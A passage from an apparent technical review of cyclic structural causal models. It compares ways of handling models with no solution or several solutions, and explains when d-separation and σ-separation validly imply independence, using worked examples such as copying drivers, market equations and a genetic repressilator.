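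*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* makes a weaker assumption in an appendix, which allows cycles and requires a unique solution only for the whole system, not for every subset. The paper's method adds small random shifts to the actions of a trained policy and learns a two-variable model that summarises how the agent's behaviour affects its total reward. The main text assumes an acyclic graph, which suits this application because an episode runs forward in time.

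For the paper's shift interventions, this is usually enough. In a model with additive noise, adding a constant to an equation has the same effect as shifting its noise. If the noise has a density that is positive everywhere, as normal noise does, the noise values without a unique solution still have probability zero after the shift. A perfect intervention, however, could leave the model without a solution. The proofs also need the states and actions to have a unique solution without the rewards. Simplicity would guarantee this in cyclic models. The paper says that unique solvability would be enough, but a unique solution for the whole system does not generally guarantee one for a part of it.

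*Equilibrium Causal Games* assumes unique solvability for every strongly connected subset. These subsets are the loops, so the assumption is equivalent to simplicity. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* instead excludes self-cycles and requires the full system of linear equations to have a unique solution. With two variables, these conditions are equivalent to simplicity, because the only nonempty subsets are each variable alone and the pair. With three or more, they are weaker than simplicity. The equations for x2, x3 and x4 in the five-variable model are an example.

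### What simplicity excludes, and the reply

Simplicity rules out every model with a self-cycle, including the market model with price, demand and supply. It also rules out systems with several equilibria. For example, if two drivers each keep to the side of the road that the other uses, they can both drive on the left or both on the right, so the pair of equations has two solutions. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) places simple SCMs between acyclic SCMs and SCMs in general, and lists two still wider classes.

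A single unusual experiment can also stop a model from being simple. The earlier model with x3 = x1·x4 + e3 and x4 = x2·x3 + e4 is not simple, because these two equations do not have exactly one solution when x1·x2 is 1. A modeller can sometimes avoid this by restricting the variables' ranges. If x1 and x2 can only take values between −0.9 and 0.9, and their noise is restricted to match, their product is never 1 and the model is simple.

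The contraction condition excludes even more. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* acknowledges that the condition must hold over the whole range of the variables, and that many realistic feedback systems violate it in parts of that range but still have a unique equilibrium. It can also be hard to verify for a simulator whose equations are not available. The paper defends the approach on the grounds that its guarantees extend to any other kind of intervention that keeps the mechanism a contraction.

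Bongers and colleagues defend simple SCMs mainly by pointing to what researchers can do with them. Methods for estimating causal effects from data carry over from acyclic models once researchers replace the rule for reading independences from the graph. Fast Causal Inference, an algorithm for learning graphs when some variables are hidden, works on simple SCMs without changes. Bongers and colleagues prove most of their results under weaker conditions on particular subsets of variables, so these results also apply to some models that aren't simple. They suggest that some of these conditions could be relaxed further.

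Hiding a variable can also make a model simple. In the market model, substituting the supply equation into the price equation gives

x_P = (x_D − e_S)/β_S

Together with the demand equation x_D = β_D·x_P + e_D, this is a simple model of price and demand, because β_D/β_S is negative and so cannot be 1. The problem in the full model arose when an experimenter fixed both demand and supply, which the smaller model cannot represent. An economist who never needs that experiment can use the smaller model without losing anything.

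This does not help with the two drivers, because both equilibria remain possible however much of the model one hides. Adding an exogenous variable that selects the side of the road would give the model a unique solution, but the modeller would then have to specify how the selection works after every intervention. The modeller could learn little about that by observing drivers who have already settled on one side.

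## Allowing no solution or several

The two drivers who copy each other can settle on either side of the road, so a model that allows only one side omits a possible outcome. Researchers who keep models without a unique solution must decide what those models predict. They can report every distribution that the solutions allow, add a rule that picks a solution, or weight the solutions by counting them.

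A slightly larger model helps to compare these options. Let X1 and X2 be 1 for a driver who keeps right and 0 for one who keeps left, and let S be 1 if the road has a keep-right sign. The first driver obeys a sign if there is one and otherwise copies the second driver, who always copies the first:

S = e

X1 = 1 if S = 1, and X1 = X2 if S = 0

X2 = X1

The noise e is 1 with probability 0.6, so 60% of roads have a sign. On those roads both drivers keep right. On the other roads, the equations hold if both keep left or both keep right.

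### Keeping every solution

Bongers and colleagues' definition of an SCM already covers this model. The model predicts a set of distributions, one for each way of choosing sides on the unsigned roads. The share of roads on which both drivers keep right can be anything from 60% to 100%. A large survey would still refute the model if it found a share of 50%, or many roads on which the drivers disagree.

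Comparing models of this kind means comparing sets of observational distributions. Bongers and colleagues call two SCMs observationally equivalent if every solution of either model has the same distribution as some solution of the other. The models are interventionally equivalent if they remain observationally equivalent after every perfect intervention, including the empty one that fixes nothing. Both definitions also apply to a subset of variables that the models share, in which case only the distributions of that subset and interventions on it matter.

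For example, the two drivers without any signs copy each other, so x1 = x2 and x2 = x1. In another model, the first driver chooses freely and only the second one copies, so x1 = x1 and x2 = x1. Both models allow every distribution in which the drivers agree, so they are observationally equivalent. But they are not interventionally equivalent, because if an experimenter makes the second driver keep right, the first driver also keeps right in the original model but can still be on either side in the other model.

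Observational equivalence is stricter than fitting the same data. Suppose the first driver tosses a fair coin and the second copies the first, so that x1 = e and x2 = x1. This model allows only one distribution, in which the drivers use each side on half the roads. All three models would fit survey data with this distribution, but the coin model is not equivalent to the other two, because they also allow other distributions.

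Any two models without a solution are observationally equivalent, because neither has a solution that the other would have to match. They may still differ under intervention. For example, the equations x1 = x2 + 1 and x2 = x1 have no solution, and neither do x1 = x2 + 2 and x2 = x1. Under do(X2 = 5), however, x1 is 6 in the first model and 7 in the second. Models without a solution are therefore worth keeping, since they can make definite predictions about experiments even though they cannot describe the system when nobody intervenes.

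A set of distributions can be very large. Bongers and colleagues give the example of the equations x1 = x1 and x2 = x2, whose graph has no edge between the two variables. A solution can still have X1 and X2 both random and always equal. In general, the choice among several solutions may depend on any other variable in the model. If we added the weather to the drivers' model, with no arrows to or from it, one solution would have the drivers on unsigned roads keep right exactly when it rains.

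The equations don't always determine counterfactuals either. In the twin model, the two copies share their noise, but each copy can have a different solution. So the equations allow both drivers to keep left in the actual copy and right in the counterfactual copy, even when there is no intervention.

### Supplying solution functions

Modular SCMs avoid this by making the choice of solution part of the model. *Markov Properties for Graphical Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Forré and Mooij, 2017) developed the underlying theory with hyperedges. *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models* (Forré and Mooij, 2018) gives an equivalent definition that needs only ordinary directed graphs.

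The function g_O that the modeller supplies for each loop O of the listed graph takes the values of the parents of O that lie outside O, including noise, and returns a value for every variable in O. For a loop of one variable, it is the ordinary causal mechanism. The functions must also be compatible. Whenever a loop O′ lies inside a loop O,

x_O = g_O(x_pa(O)∖O, e) implies x_O′ = g_O′(x_pa(O′)∖O′, e)

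If the function for the larger loop returns certain values, the function for the smaller loop must return the same values when given the matching inputs. Forré and Mooij compare this to gears. Three gears in a ring cannot turn, even though each neighbouring pair meshes. Mechanisms that work individually can likewise fail to work together once they form a cycle.

In the drivers' model, the loop {X1, X2} needs a function of S. If the road has a sign, this function must return (1, 1). If not, it can return (0, 0) or (1, 1), but not (1, 0), because the second driver's function returns 1 when its input is 1. A modeller who picks (0, 0) gets a model in which exactly 60% of roads have both drivers on the right. To represent a mixture of the two outcomes on roads without a sign, the modeller can add a coin toss to the noise and use it only in the function for the pair.

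With this extra structure, each draw of the noise gives every variable one value, computed by going through the strongly connected components in order. After a perfect intervention, the functions for the loops that remain in the graph again give exactly one distribution. A modeller can also hide both drivers by substituting their joint function into the equations of other variables. Bongers and colleagues' definition of hiding does not cover this case, because it requires a unique solution for the hidden variables.

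Compatibility also restricts what can happen after an intervention. Suppose the council puts up a sign exactly where the second driver keeps left, so that S = 1 − X2 replaces S = e. In the only solution, both drivers keep right and there is no sign. If the council now gives up signs, which is do(S = 0), the bare equations allow both drivers to keep left. Compatibility rules this out. The function for all three variables returns X1 = X2 = 1 and S = 0, so the function for the pair must return (1, 1) when S is 0. More generally, fixing a variable at the value it already has changes nothing else in a modular SCM. One would expect this of a system at rest, but the bare equations do not guarantee it.

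Forré and Mooij justify the extra functions by postulating that every subsystem is the joint effect of its direct causes. If so, two unsigned roads with drivers on different sides must differ in some cause outside the pair, perhaps in which driver used the road first. The modeller has to include that cause as noise or choose one side. The postulate is plausible for physical systems, but the modeller may know only that the cause exists.

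If ten drivers all watch one another, every nonempty subset of them is a loop, so the modeller has to supply 1,023 functions. In a simple SCM, the equations determine all of these functions, and Bongers and colleagues prove that these functions are always compatible. The modeller has a choice only when a loop has several solutions.

Modular SCMs require each loop to have a solution for all inputs. This excludes the market model with price, demand and supply, because the price equation by itself has no solution for some inputs, so no function can represent the price. The market model is excluded even though it has exactly one solution as a whole, whereas the model of the two drivers is allowed and has two solutions.

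### Counting solutions

Ferradini and colleagues obtain a single distribution without asking the modeller for anything more than the equations and the noise distribution. Their method applies to variables with finitely many values. Let p(u) be the probability of the noise value u and N(u) the number of solutions for that value. The average number of solutions is

N̄ = Σ_u p(u)·N(u)

Each solution for the noise value u gets the weight p(u), and dividing by N̄ makes the weights add up to one:

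Pr(x) = (1/N̄) · Σ_u p(u)·[x solves the equations for u]

The bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. If N̄ is 0, the rule gives no distribution, and Ferradini and colleagues call the model inconsistent.

Their example with a coin u, mentioned earlier, is

x1 = x2

x2 = x1 ⊕ u

where ⊕ is addition modulo 2. The solutions are (0, 0) and (1, 1) if u = 0, and there are none if u = 1. With a fair coin, N̄ = ½·2 + ½·0 = 1. The rule therefore gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) a probability of ½ each.

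The rule also makes the coin unfair, because it changes the probability of a noise value u to p(u)·N(u)/N̄, which is 1 for u = 0 and 0 for u = 1. Bongers and colleagues' definition of a solution does not allow this change. The coin's original bias hardly matters here. If u were 0 with probability 0.01, N̄ would fall to 0.02, but the resulting distribution would be the same.

Ferradini and colleagues derive the rule by cutting the cycle open, an idea they take from quantum teleportation. In the example, one can cut at x1:

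1. Draw a random guess r for x1, with 0 and 1 equally likely.
2. Compute x2 = r ⊕ u from the guess, and then x1 = x2.
3. Keep the draw if x1 equals r, and discard it otherwise.

Of the four equally likely pairs (r, u), only the two with u = 0 pass the check. They give x1 = x2 = 0 and x1 = x2 = 1. Ferradini and colleagues prove that the result does not depend on where one cuts the graph or which valid version of the guessing procedure one uses.

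They call a model averagely uniquely solvable if N̄ = 1, as in this example. These are exactly the models in which the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable, as in an acyclic model. Each factor is the probability of a variable's value given its parents, calculated from that variable's equation and the original noise. In the example, the factor for x1 is 1 when x1 = x2 and 0 otherwise, and the factor for x2 is always ½. Their product is ½ at (0, 0) and (1, 1). In the final distribution x2 always equals x1, so the conditional probability of x2 given x1 is 1 at both points, not ½.

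Discarding draws can create dependence between noise variables. In another example, x3 and x4 are independent coin flips, with x1 = x2 ⊕ x3 and x2 = x1 ⊕ x4. A solution exists only if x3 = x4, so discarding the other draws makes the two flips perfectly correlated. The standard graphical test for acyclic models, d-separation, wrongly implies they are independent.

Ferradini and colleagues therefore introduce p-separation, where p stands for post-selection (keeping only some of the draws). To test for it, one cuts the graph until it has no cycles, adds a node for each guess and each check, and applies d-separation while treating the results of the checks as known. Two sets of variables are p-separated if at least one way of cutting the graph separates them. A single way is enough because all cuts give the same distribution.

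They prove that p-separation is sound and complete for all models whose variables take finitely many values, except inconsistent ones. Soundness means that p-separated variables are independent in every such model with the given graph. Completeness means that if variables are not p-separated, at least one such model with that graph makes them dependent. In the example, every cut adds a check that both x3 and x4 influence, so x3 and x4 are not p-separated. Holding x1 and x2 fixed as well makes them p-separated.

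The rule treats all solutions for a given noise value as equally likely, so the probabilities depend on how the modeller describes the outcomes. If two drivers who copy each other can be on the left or the right, each side has probability ½. If the modeller distinguishes two positions on the right, near the kerb and near the centre, there are three solutions and the right side has probability ⅔. The rule also gives equal weight to an equilibrium that a system would leave after the slightest disturbance and one it always returns to.

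### What each approach predicts after an intervention

Ferradini and colleagues leave interventions to future work, but one can apply their rule to the equations that remain after an intervention. For the drivers' model with random signs, the three approaches then give the following shares of roads on which the first driver keeps right:

| Intervention | All solutions | Modular SCM that picks left | Counting |
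|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% to 100% | 60% | 71% |
| Second driver keeps left, do(X2 = 0) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| No signs, do(S = 0) | 0% to 100% | 0% | 50% |

Fixing the second driver's side breaks the loop, so the equations alone determine the answer. Removing the signs leaves the loop in place on every road, and the equations then do not determine which side the drivers will choose.

In the modular SCM in the table, all drivers keep left once the signs are gone, including those who used to keep right because of a sign. If the modeller expects those drivers to stay on the right out of habit, the function for the pair can use e as well as S. It then returns (1, 1) on roads that would have had a sign, and the share after do(S = 0) is 60%. Both versions give the same distribution without an intervention, so the modeller cannot use a survey to choose between them and needs an experiment or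 knowledge of how drivers behave over time. Bongers and colleagues mention a wider class, causal constraints models, that can represent how the equilibrium depends on the starting conditions, but these models have no single graph that shows both the independences and the causal relations.

Counting solutions also changes the share of roads with a sign. Without an intervention, unsigned roads have two solutions and signed roads have one, so unsigned roads count double. The share of signed roads is then 0.6/1.4, or about 43%, although the modeller set it at 60%. Under do(X2 = 0), which makes the second driver keep left, every road has one solution and the share returns to 60%. The intervention therefore appears to increase the share of signed roads, even though no equation lets the drivers affect the signs.

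The coin example is similar. Without an intervention, x2 always equals x1. Under do(X1 = 1), the coin is fair again, so x2 differs from x1 half the time, even though x1 was often 1 before. In a modular SCM, fixing a variable at a value it already has could not cause such a change.

These results make sense if something actually discards the inconsistent draws. Ferradini and colleagues are motivated partly by physics, where some solutions of general relativity contain causal loops and one might argue that inconsistent histories cannot occur. On ordinary roads, nothing removes signs to correct the number of solutions. An economist or engineer who uses the rule for a feedback system should therefore check whether N(u) is the same for every noise value. If it is, the noise keeps its distribution, and the only remaining assumption is that all solutions are equally likely.

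## What the graph of a cyclic model does and does not tell

When a model has cycles, a missing path in the graph does not guarantee that there is no effect, and a blocked connection does not guarantee independence. Either inference can fail even if the equations have exactly one solution.

### An effect without a path

Bongers and colleagues give an example with four variables. The noise e is standard normal, and the bracket [x1 = x3] is 1 if x1 equals x3 and 0 otherwise:

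x1 = e

x2 = x2·(1 − [x1 = x3]) + 1

x3 = x3

x4 = x3

Any value of x3 satisfies the equation for x3. But if x3 differs from x1, the equation for x2 becomes x2 = x2 + 1, which has no solution. If x3 equals x1, that equation becomes x2 = 1. So the only solution is x1 = x3 = x4 = e and x2 = 1.

The graph has the arrows 1 → 2, 3 → 2 and 3 → 4, and self-cycles at 2 and 3. The only arrow out of x1 leads to x2, and no arrow leads from x2 to any other variable, so no directed path leads from x1 to x4. Yet if an experimenter sets x1 to 5, x3 and x4 must also be 5.

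The influence runs backwards along the arrow 3 → 2. The equation for x2 holds only if x1 and x3 match, and the equation for x3 allows x3 to match x1. If x2 and x3 are hidden by substituting their solution, the equation for x4 becomes x4 = x1. The graph of the resulting model has an arrow from x1 to x4, which the latent projection of the original graph lacks.

The model describes no process that makes x3 follow x1. In a real system, such a process would be an influence of x1 on x3, so a modeller who sees this behaviour should suspect that the model is missing an arrow.

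### Ancestral unique solvability

A set of variables is ancestral if it contains all the ancestors of its members. Bongers and colleagues call an SCM ancestrally uniquely solvable if it is uniquely solvable with respect to every ancestral set. For each variable, a modeller only has to check the set consisting of that variable and its ancestors.

In the example, the set for x2 is {1, 2, 3}, whose equations have a unique solution. The set for x4 is {3, 4}. Its equations, x3 = x3 and x4 = x3, have infinitely many solutions, so the model fails the condition.

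The condition rules out effects without a directed path. Suppose no directed path leads from X to Y. Then X is not an ancestor of Y, so the equations for Y and its ancestors do not depend on X. If these equations have a unique solution, they determine Y from the noise alone. An intervention on X leaves them unchanged, so Y keeps its value, provided the changed model still has a solution.

A unique solution for the whole model is not enough, as the example shows, except in linear models. There, the determinant of I − B is the product of the determinants for the strongly connected components, so if it is nonzero, so are they, and every ancestral set has a unique solution. Simple SCMs always meet the condition, and so do some models that are not simple, such as the market model with price, demand and supply. Every variable in that model is an ancestor of every other, so the only nonempty ancestral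 set is the whole model, which has a unique solution despite the self-cycle at price.

*Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations* proves a similar result for systems that change randomly over time. If the equations for every subset of the processes have an essentially unique solution, then forcing one process onto a chosen course does not change the distribution of any process to which it has no directed path.

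### Finding arrows by experiment

If the absence of a path implies the absence of an effect, then an observed effect implies a path. Proposition 7.1 of Bongers and colleagues makes this precise for any set O of variables that contains i and j. Suppose an experimenter fixes all the variables in O except i and j, and then sets x_i to two different values in turn. If the distribution of x_j differs between the two settings, the latent projection of the graph onto O has an arrow from i to j.

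The proposition requires the distribution of x_j to be unique under each setting. It also requires the model to be uniquely solvable with respect to j and its ancestors in the graph without i, after the experimenter has fixed the other variables in O.

If O contains all the endogenous variables, the experiment detects an arrow from i to j in the model's own graph. If O contains only i and j, the experiment detects a directed path from i to j, which may run through other variables.

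In the linear pair x1 = a·x2 + e1 and x2 = b·x1 + e2 with b = 0.4, the only ancestor of x2 without x1 is x2 itself, and it has no self-cycle, so the solvability condition holds. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 raises the average of x2 by 0.4, which shows that the graph has the arrow 1 → 2. In the example with x3 = x3, the proposition does not apply to x1 and x4, because the ancestors of x4 without x1 are x3 and x4, whose equations have many solutions.

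An experiment that finds no effect does not prove that there is no arrow. Bongers and colleagues give the acyclic model

x1 = e1

x2 = x1·e2

where e1 and e2 are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Changing x1 reverses the sign of x2, so x1 is a parent of x2. But x2 is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever x1 is. The model x1 = e1, x2 = e2 has no arrow and gives the same distributions, both without intervention and after every perfect intervention.

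For instance, let x1 be a treatment and x2 a patient's recovery. In the model with the arrow, half of the patients recover only if they receive the treatment, and the other half only if they do not. In a randomised trial, the recovery rate would be the same in both groups. In the model without the arrow, no patient's recovery depends on the treatment, so the two models differ only in their counterfactuals.

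This requires e2 to be 1 or −1 with exactly equal probability. If e2 were 1 with probability 0.6, changing x1 from −1 to 1 would raise the probability that x2 is 1 from 0.4 to 0.6, and a large enough trial would detect this effect.

### Finding shared noise

To detect a bidirected edge, an experimenter can compare what happens when x_i is set to a value with what happens when it takes that value by itself. Consider

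x1 = e1

x2 = x1·e1

where e1 is again 1 or −1 with equal probability. Without an intervention, x2 equals e1², which is always 1. Under do(X1 = 1), x2 equals e1, which is −1 half the time. The two results differ because e1 affects both variables, and the experimenter has cut its link to x1 only.

Proposition 7.2 of Bongers and colleagues generalises this. Again the experimenter fixes all the variables in O except i and j. If the distribution of x_j under do(X_i = ξ) differs from its conditional distribution given x_i = ξ, then i ↔ j is in the latent projection onto O. The difference must hold for every version of the conditional distribution, since versions can differ on a set of probability zero. The proposition has similar uniqueness conditions, and it also requires that j is not an ancestor of i in the graph obtained by fixing the other variables.

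This last requirement matters in feedback systems. In the earlier linear pair, the regression slope of 0.72 differs from the effect of 0.4 because x2 influences x1, even though the two variables share no noise. If only one of two variables is an ancestor of the other, a researcher can choose their roles so that the proposition applies. If they lie on a common cycle, the proposition applies in neither direction, and Bongers and colleagues know of no simple sufficient condition for detecting a bidirected edge between them.

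Some bidirected edges are undetectable even in acyclic models. In the model x1 = e1, x2 = e1·e2, with the same random signs as before, both variables depend on e1, so the graph has the edge 1 ↔ 2. But e1·e2 is independent of e1 and equally likely to be 1 or −1. Bongers and colleagues show that this model has the same observational, interventional and counterfactual distributions as the model x1 = e1, x2 = e2. The edge therefore reflects how the modeller wrote the noise terms, and it can't be confirmed or refuted with any data.

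### d-separation

The standard rule for reading independences from a graph is d-separation, originally developed for acyclic graphs. A node on a path is a collider if both of its neighboring edges on the path have arrowheads pointing at it, as in i → k ← j or i ↔ k ← j. All other nodes on the path, including the two ends, are non-colliders.

A set C blocks a path if at least one of these holds:

- The path contains a non-collider that is in C.
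- The path contains a collider that is neither in C nor an ancestor of a node in C.

C d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. In an acyclic SCM, variables that C d-separates are always independent given C.

Suppose that a cold winter raises both the demand for heating oil and the cost of shipping it, and that demand and shipping cost both raise the price. Two paths connect demand and shipping cost, one through winter and one through price. Winter is a non-collider on the first path, so knowing how cold the winter is blocks it. Price is a collider on the second path, so that path is blocked unless we know the price. Demand and shipping cost are therefore independent given how cold the winter is, but become dependent if we also know the price. For example, a high price despite cheap shipping suggests that demand was strong.

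### Where d-separation fails

Cyclic models can violate this rule. Bongers and colleagues use a counterexample that goes back to work by Peter Spirtes in the 1990s:

x1 = e1

x2 = e2

x3 = x1·x4 + e3

x4 = x2·x3 + e4

The last two equations are the earlier pair that has no unique solution when x1·x2 is 1. To keep the model simple, let x1 and x2 again take only values strictly between −1 and 1, with e1 and e2 uniform on that interval. e3 and e4 are standard normal, and all four noise terms are independent.

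The graph has the arrows 1 → 3, 2 → 4, 3 → 4 and 4 → 3. Two paths connect x1 and x2:

- On 1 → 3 → 4 ← 2, x3 is a non-collider and x4 is a collider.
- On 1 → 3 ← 4 ← 2, x3 is a collider and x4 is a non-collider.

Each path contains x3 or x4 as a non-collider, so the set {3, 4} d-separates x1 and x2. If the rule held, x1 and x2 would be independent given x3 and x4.

To test this, we need the joint density of the four variables. For fixed x1 and x2, the equations give the noise in terms of x3 and x4:

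e3 = x3 − x1·x4

e4 = x4 − x2·x3

The density of (x3, x4) is the density of (e3, e4) at these values, multiplied by the factor by which the map from (x3, x4) to (e3, e4) stretches areas. That factor is the absolute value of the determinant of the matrix with rows (1, −x1) and (−x2, 1), which is |1 − x1·x2|. Since x1 and x2 each have density ½, the joint density is

p(x1, x2, x3, x4) = ¼ · φ(x3 − x1·x4) · φ(x4 − x2·x3) · |1 − x1·x2|

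where φ is the standard normal density.

If x1 and x2 were independent given x3 and x4, then for fixed x3 and x4 this expression would be a function of x1 times a function of x2. Of the two factors with φ, one contains only x1 and the other only x2, so |1 − x1·x2| would also have to be such a product. For any product a(x1)·b(x2), multiplying the values at (0, 0) and (½, ½) gives the same result as multiplying those at (0, ½) and (½, 0). For |1 − x1·x2|, the results are ¾ and 1, so x1 and x2 are dependent given x3 and x4.

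Given x3 = x4 = 0, the density of x1 and x2 is (1 − x1·x2)/4, so they have opposite signs with probability 5/8 and their correlation is −1/3. The feedback between x3 and x4 amplifies the noise when x1 and x2 have the same sign, which tends to drive x3 and x4 away from zero, and dampens the noise when the signs are opposite. Observing x3 = x4 = 0 is therefore evidence that x1 and x2 have opposite signs.

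The failure can also occur when the equations don't multiply variables together. Forré and Mooij give an example with four variables in a ring, X2 → X3 → X4 → X5 → X2. Each variable equals tanh(0.9·x + 0.5) plus its own noise, where x is the value of the previous variable in the ring. The set {X3, X5} d-separates X2 and X4, but Forré and Mooij note that computations or simulations show that X2 and X4 are dependent given X3 and X5.

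A determinant explains this too. If each equation has the form x_i = f_i(x) + e_i with independent noise, and every noise value gives exactly one solution, the joint density contains the factor |det(I − D)|, where D is the matrix of derivatives of the functions f_i. For the ring this factor is

1 − 0.9⁴ · s(x2) · s(x3) · s(x4) · s(x5), with s(x) = 1 − tanh²(0.9·x + 0.5).

With x3 and x5 fixed, it has the form 1 − c·s(x2)·s(x4), which again cannot be written as a function of x2 times a function of x4.

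### Solving the loops first

A safe way to read independences is to remove the cycles before applying d-separation. If an SCM is uniquely solvable with respect to each strongly connected component, a modeller can replace the equations of each component by its solution function. This gives an acyclic model with the same observational distribution. Bongers and colleagues call it an acyclification. In the four-variable example, {3, 4} is the only component with more than one variable, and its equations become

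x3 = (x1·e4 + e3)/(1 − x1·x2)

x4 = (x2·e3 + e4)/(1 − x1·x2)

In the new graph, x1 and x2 are parents of both x3 and x4, and x3 and x4 share noise. On the path 1 → 3 ← 2, x3 is a collider, so conditioning on x3 opens the path. The graph therefore does not imply that x1 and x2 are independent given x3 and x4.

The acyclification is not suitable for predicting the effects of interventions. In the original model, do(X3 = 1) changes the fourth equation to x4 = x2 + e4. In the acyclified model, the equation for x4 does not contain x3, so the same intervention leaves x4 unchanged.

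One can also acyclify a graph without knowing the equations:

- Draw an arrow from j to i if j lies outside the component of i and is a parent of at least one variable in that component.
- Draw a bidirected edge between any two variables in the same component.
- If a bidirected edge joins two components, draw one between every variable in one component and every variable in the other.

The acyclified graph may have more edges than necessary. For example, the equations x1 = x2 − e and x2 = ½·x1 + e have the solution x1 = 0 and x2 = e. The graph has the edge 1 ↔ 2, although x1 is constant and so has no parents in the acyclified equations.

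### σ-separation

Forré and Mooij translated this procedure into a criterion called σ-separation, which a modeller can apply directly to the original graph. The one difference from d-separation is that a non-collider in C that is not an end of the path blocks the path only if it points, along the path, to a neighbour in a different strongly connected component. Claassen and Mooij call such non-colliders blockable, and those that point only to neighbours in their own component unblockable.

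On the path 1 → 3 → 4 ← 2, conditioning on x3 does not block the path, because x3 points to x4, which is in the same component. Conditioning on x4 does not block it either, because x4 is a collider. So {3, 4} does not σ-separate x1 and x2, which is consistent with the joint density. Forré and Mooij explain the criterion by saying that variables inside a loop depend on each other so strongly that conditioning can interrupt the dependence only where an arrow leaves the loop.

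To compare the two criteria, consider also a linear version of the model:

x3 = a·x1 + b·x4 + e3

x4 = c·x2 + d·x3 + e4

Here the coefficients are nonzero, bd is not 1, and x1 and x2 have the same distributions as before. The graph is the same, but the results differ:

| Known variables | d-separated? | σ-separated? | x1 and x2, nonlinear model | x1 and x2, linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Independent | Independent |
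| x3 | No | No | Dependent | Dependent |
| x3 and x4 | Yes | No | Dependent | Independent |

Any set that σ-separates two variables also d-separates them. The two criteria agree in an acyclic graph, where every component is a single variable, but in a cyclic graph σ-separation may imply fewer independences. In particular, no set σ-separates two variables in the same component, because the acyclified graph always has a bidirected edge between them. The missing edge between X2 and X4 in the ring therefore implies no independence between them under σ-separation.

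### When each criterion is valid

Theorem 6.3 of Bongers and colleagues applies to uniquely solvable SCMs. The σ-separation criterion is valid if the model is uniquely solvable with respect to each strongly connected component. The d-separation criterion is valid if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The model is acyclic.
- All endogenous variables are discrete and the model is ancestrally uniquely solvable.
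- The model is linear, each equation contains at least one noise variable with a nonzero coefficient, and the noise has a joint density.

Linear models are special, at least if each variable has its own independent noise, because their derivatives are constants and so the determinant is too. In the linear version above, it is 1 − bd. The joint density is then a constant times one factor for each equation, and x1 and x2 never appear in the same factor.

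For discrete variables, the probability formula has no determinant, because stretching space does not change the probabilities of single points. If each variable has its own noise and every noise value gives exactly one solution, the probability of a point x is the product, over all variables i, of the probability that the noise e_i satisfies variable i's equation at x.

Even if each component has a solution, two unconnected variables can be dependent when the solutions are not unique. This can happen in the earlier model x1 = x1, x2 = x2.

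*σ-Maximal Ancestral Graphs* (2025) extends a class of graphs for models with hidden variables to cyclic systems. It gives the same division for simple SCMs, in that σ-separation always applies and d-separation applies in the acyclic, linear and discrete cases. Simple SCMs remain simple under intervention, so σ-separation is also valid for their interventional distributions, using the graph without the arrows that the intervention removes. σ-separation is the safer choice when cycles are possible and the form of the equations is unknown, and *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* adopts it for this reason.

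### An error about discrete models

In the 1996 conference paper *Identifying Independencies in Causal Graphs with Feedback*, Pearl and Dechter (2013) stated that d-separation is valid for every discrete feedback system in which the noise terms are independent and the equations have exactly one solution for each noise value. They did not require unique solutions for ancestral sets.

Their own example has the same graph as the four-variable model, with x1 and x2 binary and x3 and x4 between 1 and 4. The equation for x3 applies one of two functions to x4, depending on a switch that is on if x1 or a private noise variable is 1. The equation for x4 uses the same two functions in the same way, with a switch that depends on x2. Each of the four combinations of switches gives a different pair of values for x3 and x4, so x3 and x4 together determine both switches. Because the switches depend on separate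 noise, learning x1 gives no further information about x2 once x3 and x4 are known, as d-separation implies.

The general statement is false, however. Neal (2011), in *On Deducing Conditional Independence from d-Separation in Causal Graphs with Feedback*, a note first published in 2000, gives a counterexample with seven binary variables. All sums are modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0:

- X1, X4 and X5 are independent fair coins.
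- X2 and X3 form a loop, and their equations hold whenever X3 = X1 + X2. This leaves X2 free to be 0 or 1.
- X6 and X7 form another loop. If X2 + X4 + X5 is 1, their equations require X6 = X7 + 1 and X7 = X6, which is impossible. If the sum is 0, both variables are 0.

The whole system therefore has exactly one solution for each outcome of the coins, with X2 = X4 + X5. Every path between X4 and X5 passes through the loop of X6 and X7 and has a collider there. Neither X6 nor X7 is an ancestor of X2, so X2 d-separates X4 and X5. But given X2, the value of X4 determines X5, since their sum must equal X2.

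As in the example with x3 = x3, variables at the end of the causal chain restrict those further up. X4 and X5 are not ancestors of X2, but an experimenter who sets both also determines X2. The set {1, 2, 3}, which contains X2, X3 and their ancestors, has two solutions for each value of X1, so the model is not ancestrally uniquely solvable.

Neal traces the error to one step of the proof. To find out whether some variables are independent, Pearl and Dechter delete all variables except those and their ancestors. They argue that every equation can be satisfied for any values of its inputs, so the deleted equations cannot restrict the remaining variables. Each equation can be satisfied on its own, but the equations for X6 and X7 cannot both be satisfied when X2 + X4 + X5 is 1.

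Neal reports a repair, suggested by Pearl, that requires both a unique solution and a scheme for updating the variables that reaches this solution from any starting values. Information then flows only along the arrows, so a variable's non-ancestors cannot affect its value. Neal's model does not meet this condition, because for some starting values X6 and X7 flip back and forth forever. Neal accepts the condition as natural but notes that having to verify it makes cyclic models less attractive. The condition of Bongers and colleagues, ancestral unique solvability, involves only the equations, not an updating scheme.

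### Systems observed through time

D-separation can fail in nonlinear cyclic models partly because these models leave out time. *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations* proves that, when each variable is a whole path through time, d-separation is valid for a class of systems driven by additive Brownian noise, including nonlinear systems with cyclic graphs.

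The paper's main example is the repressilator, a genetic circuit in the bacterium *E. coli*. Three genes, lacI, tetR and cI, inhibit one another in a ring. Each gene produces messenger RNA, which produces a protein that suppresses the messenger RNA of the next gene. The tetR protein also suppresses GFP, a fourth gene outside the ring.

Given the messenger RNA of both genes, the lacI and tetR proteins are d-separated but not σ-separated. One path leads from the lacI protein through the tetR messenger RNA to the tetR protein. The other leads from the tetR protein through cI and the lacI messenger RNA to the lacI protein. The proteins are d-separated because the messenger RNA is a non-collider on both paths. They are not σ-separated because every arrow on these paths stays inside the ring. The theorem shows that d-separation is valid here, so the two proteins are independent given the full history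 of both kinds of messenger RNA.

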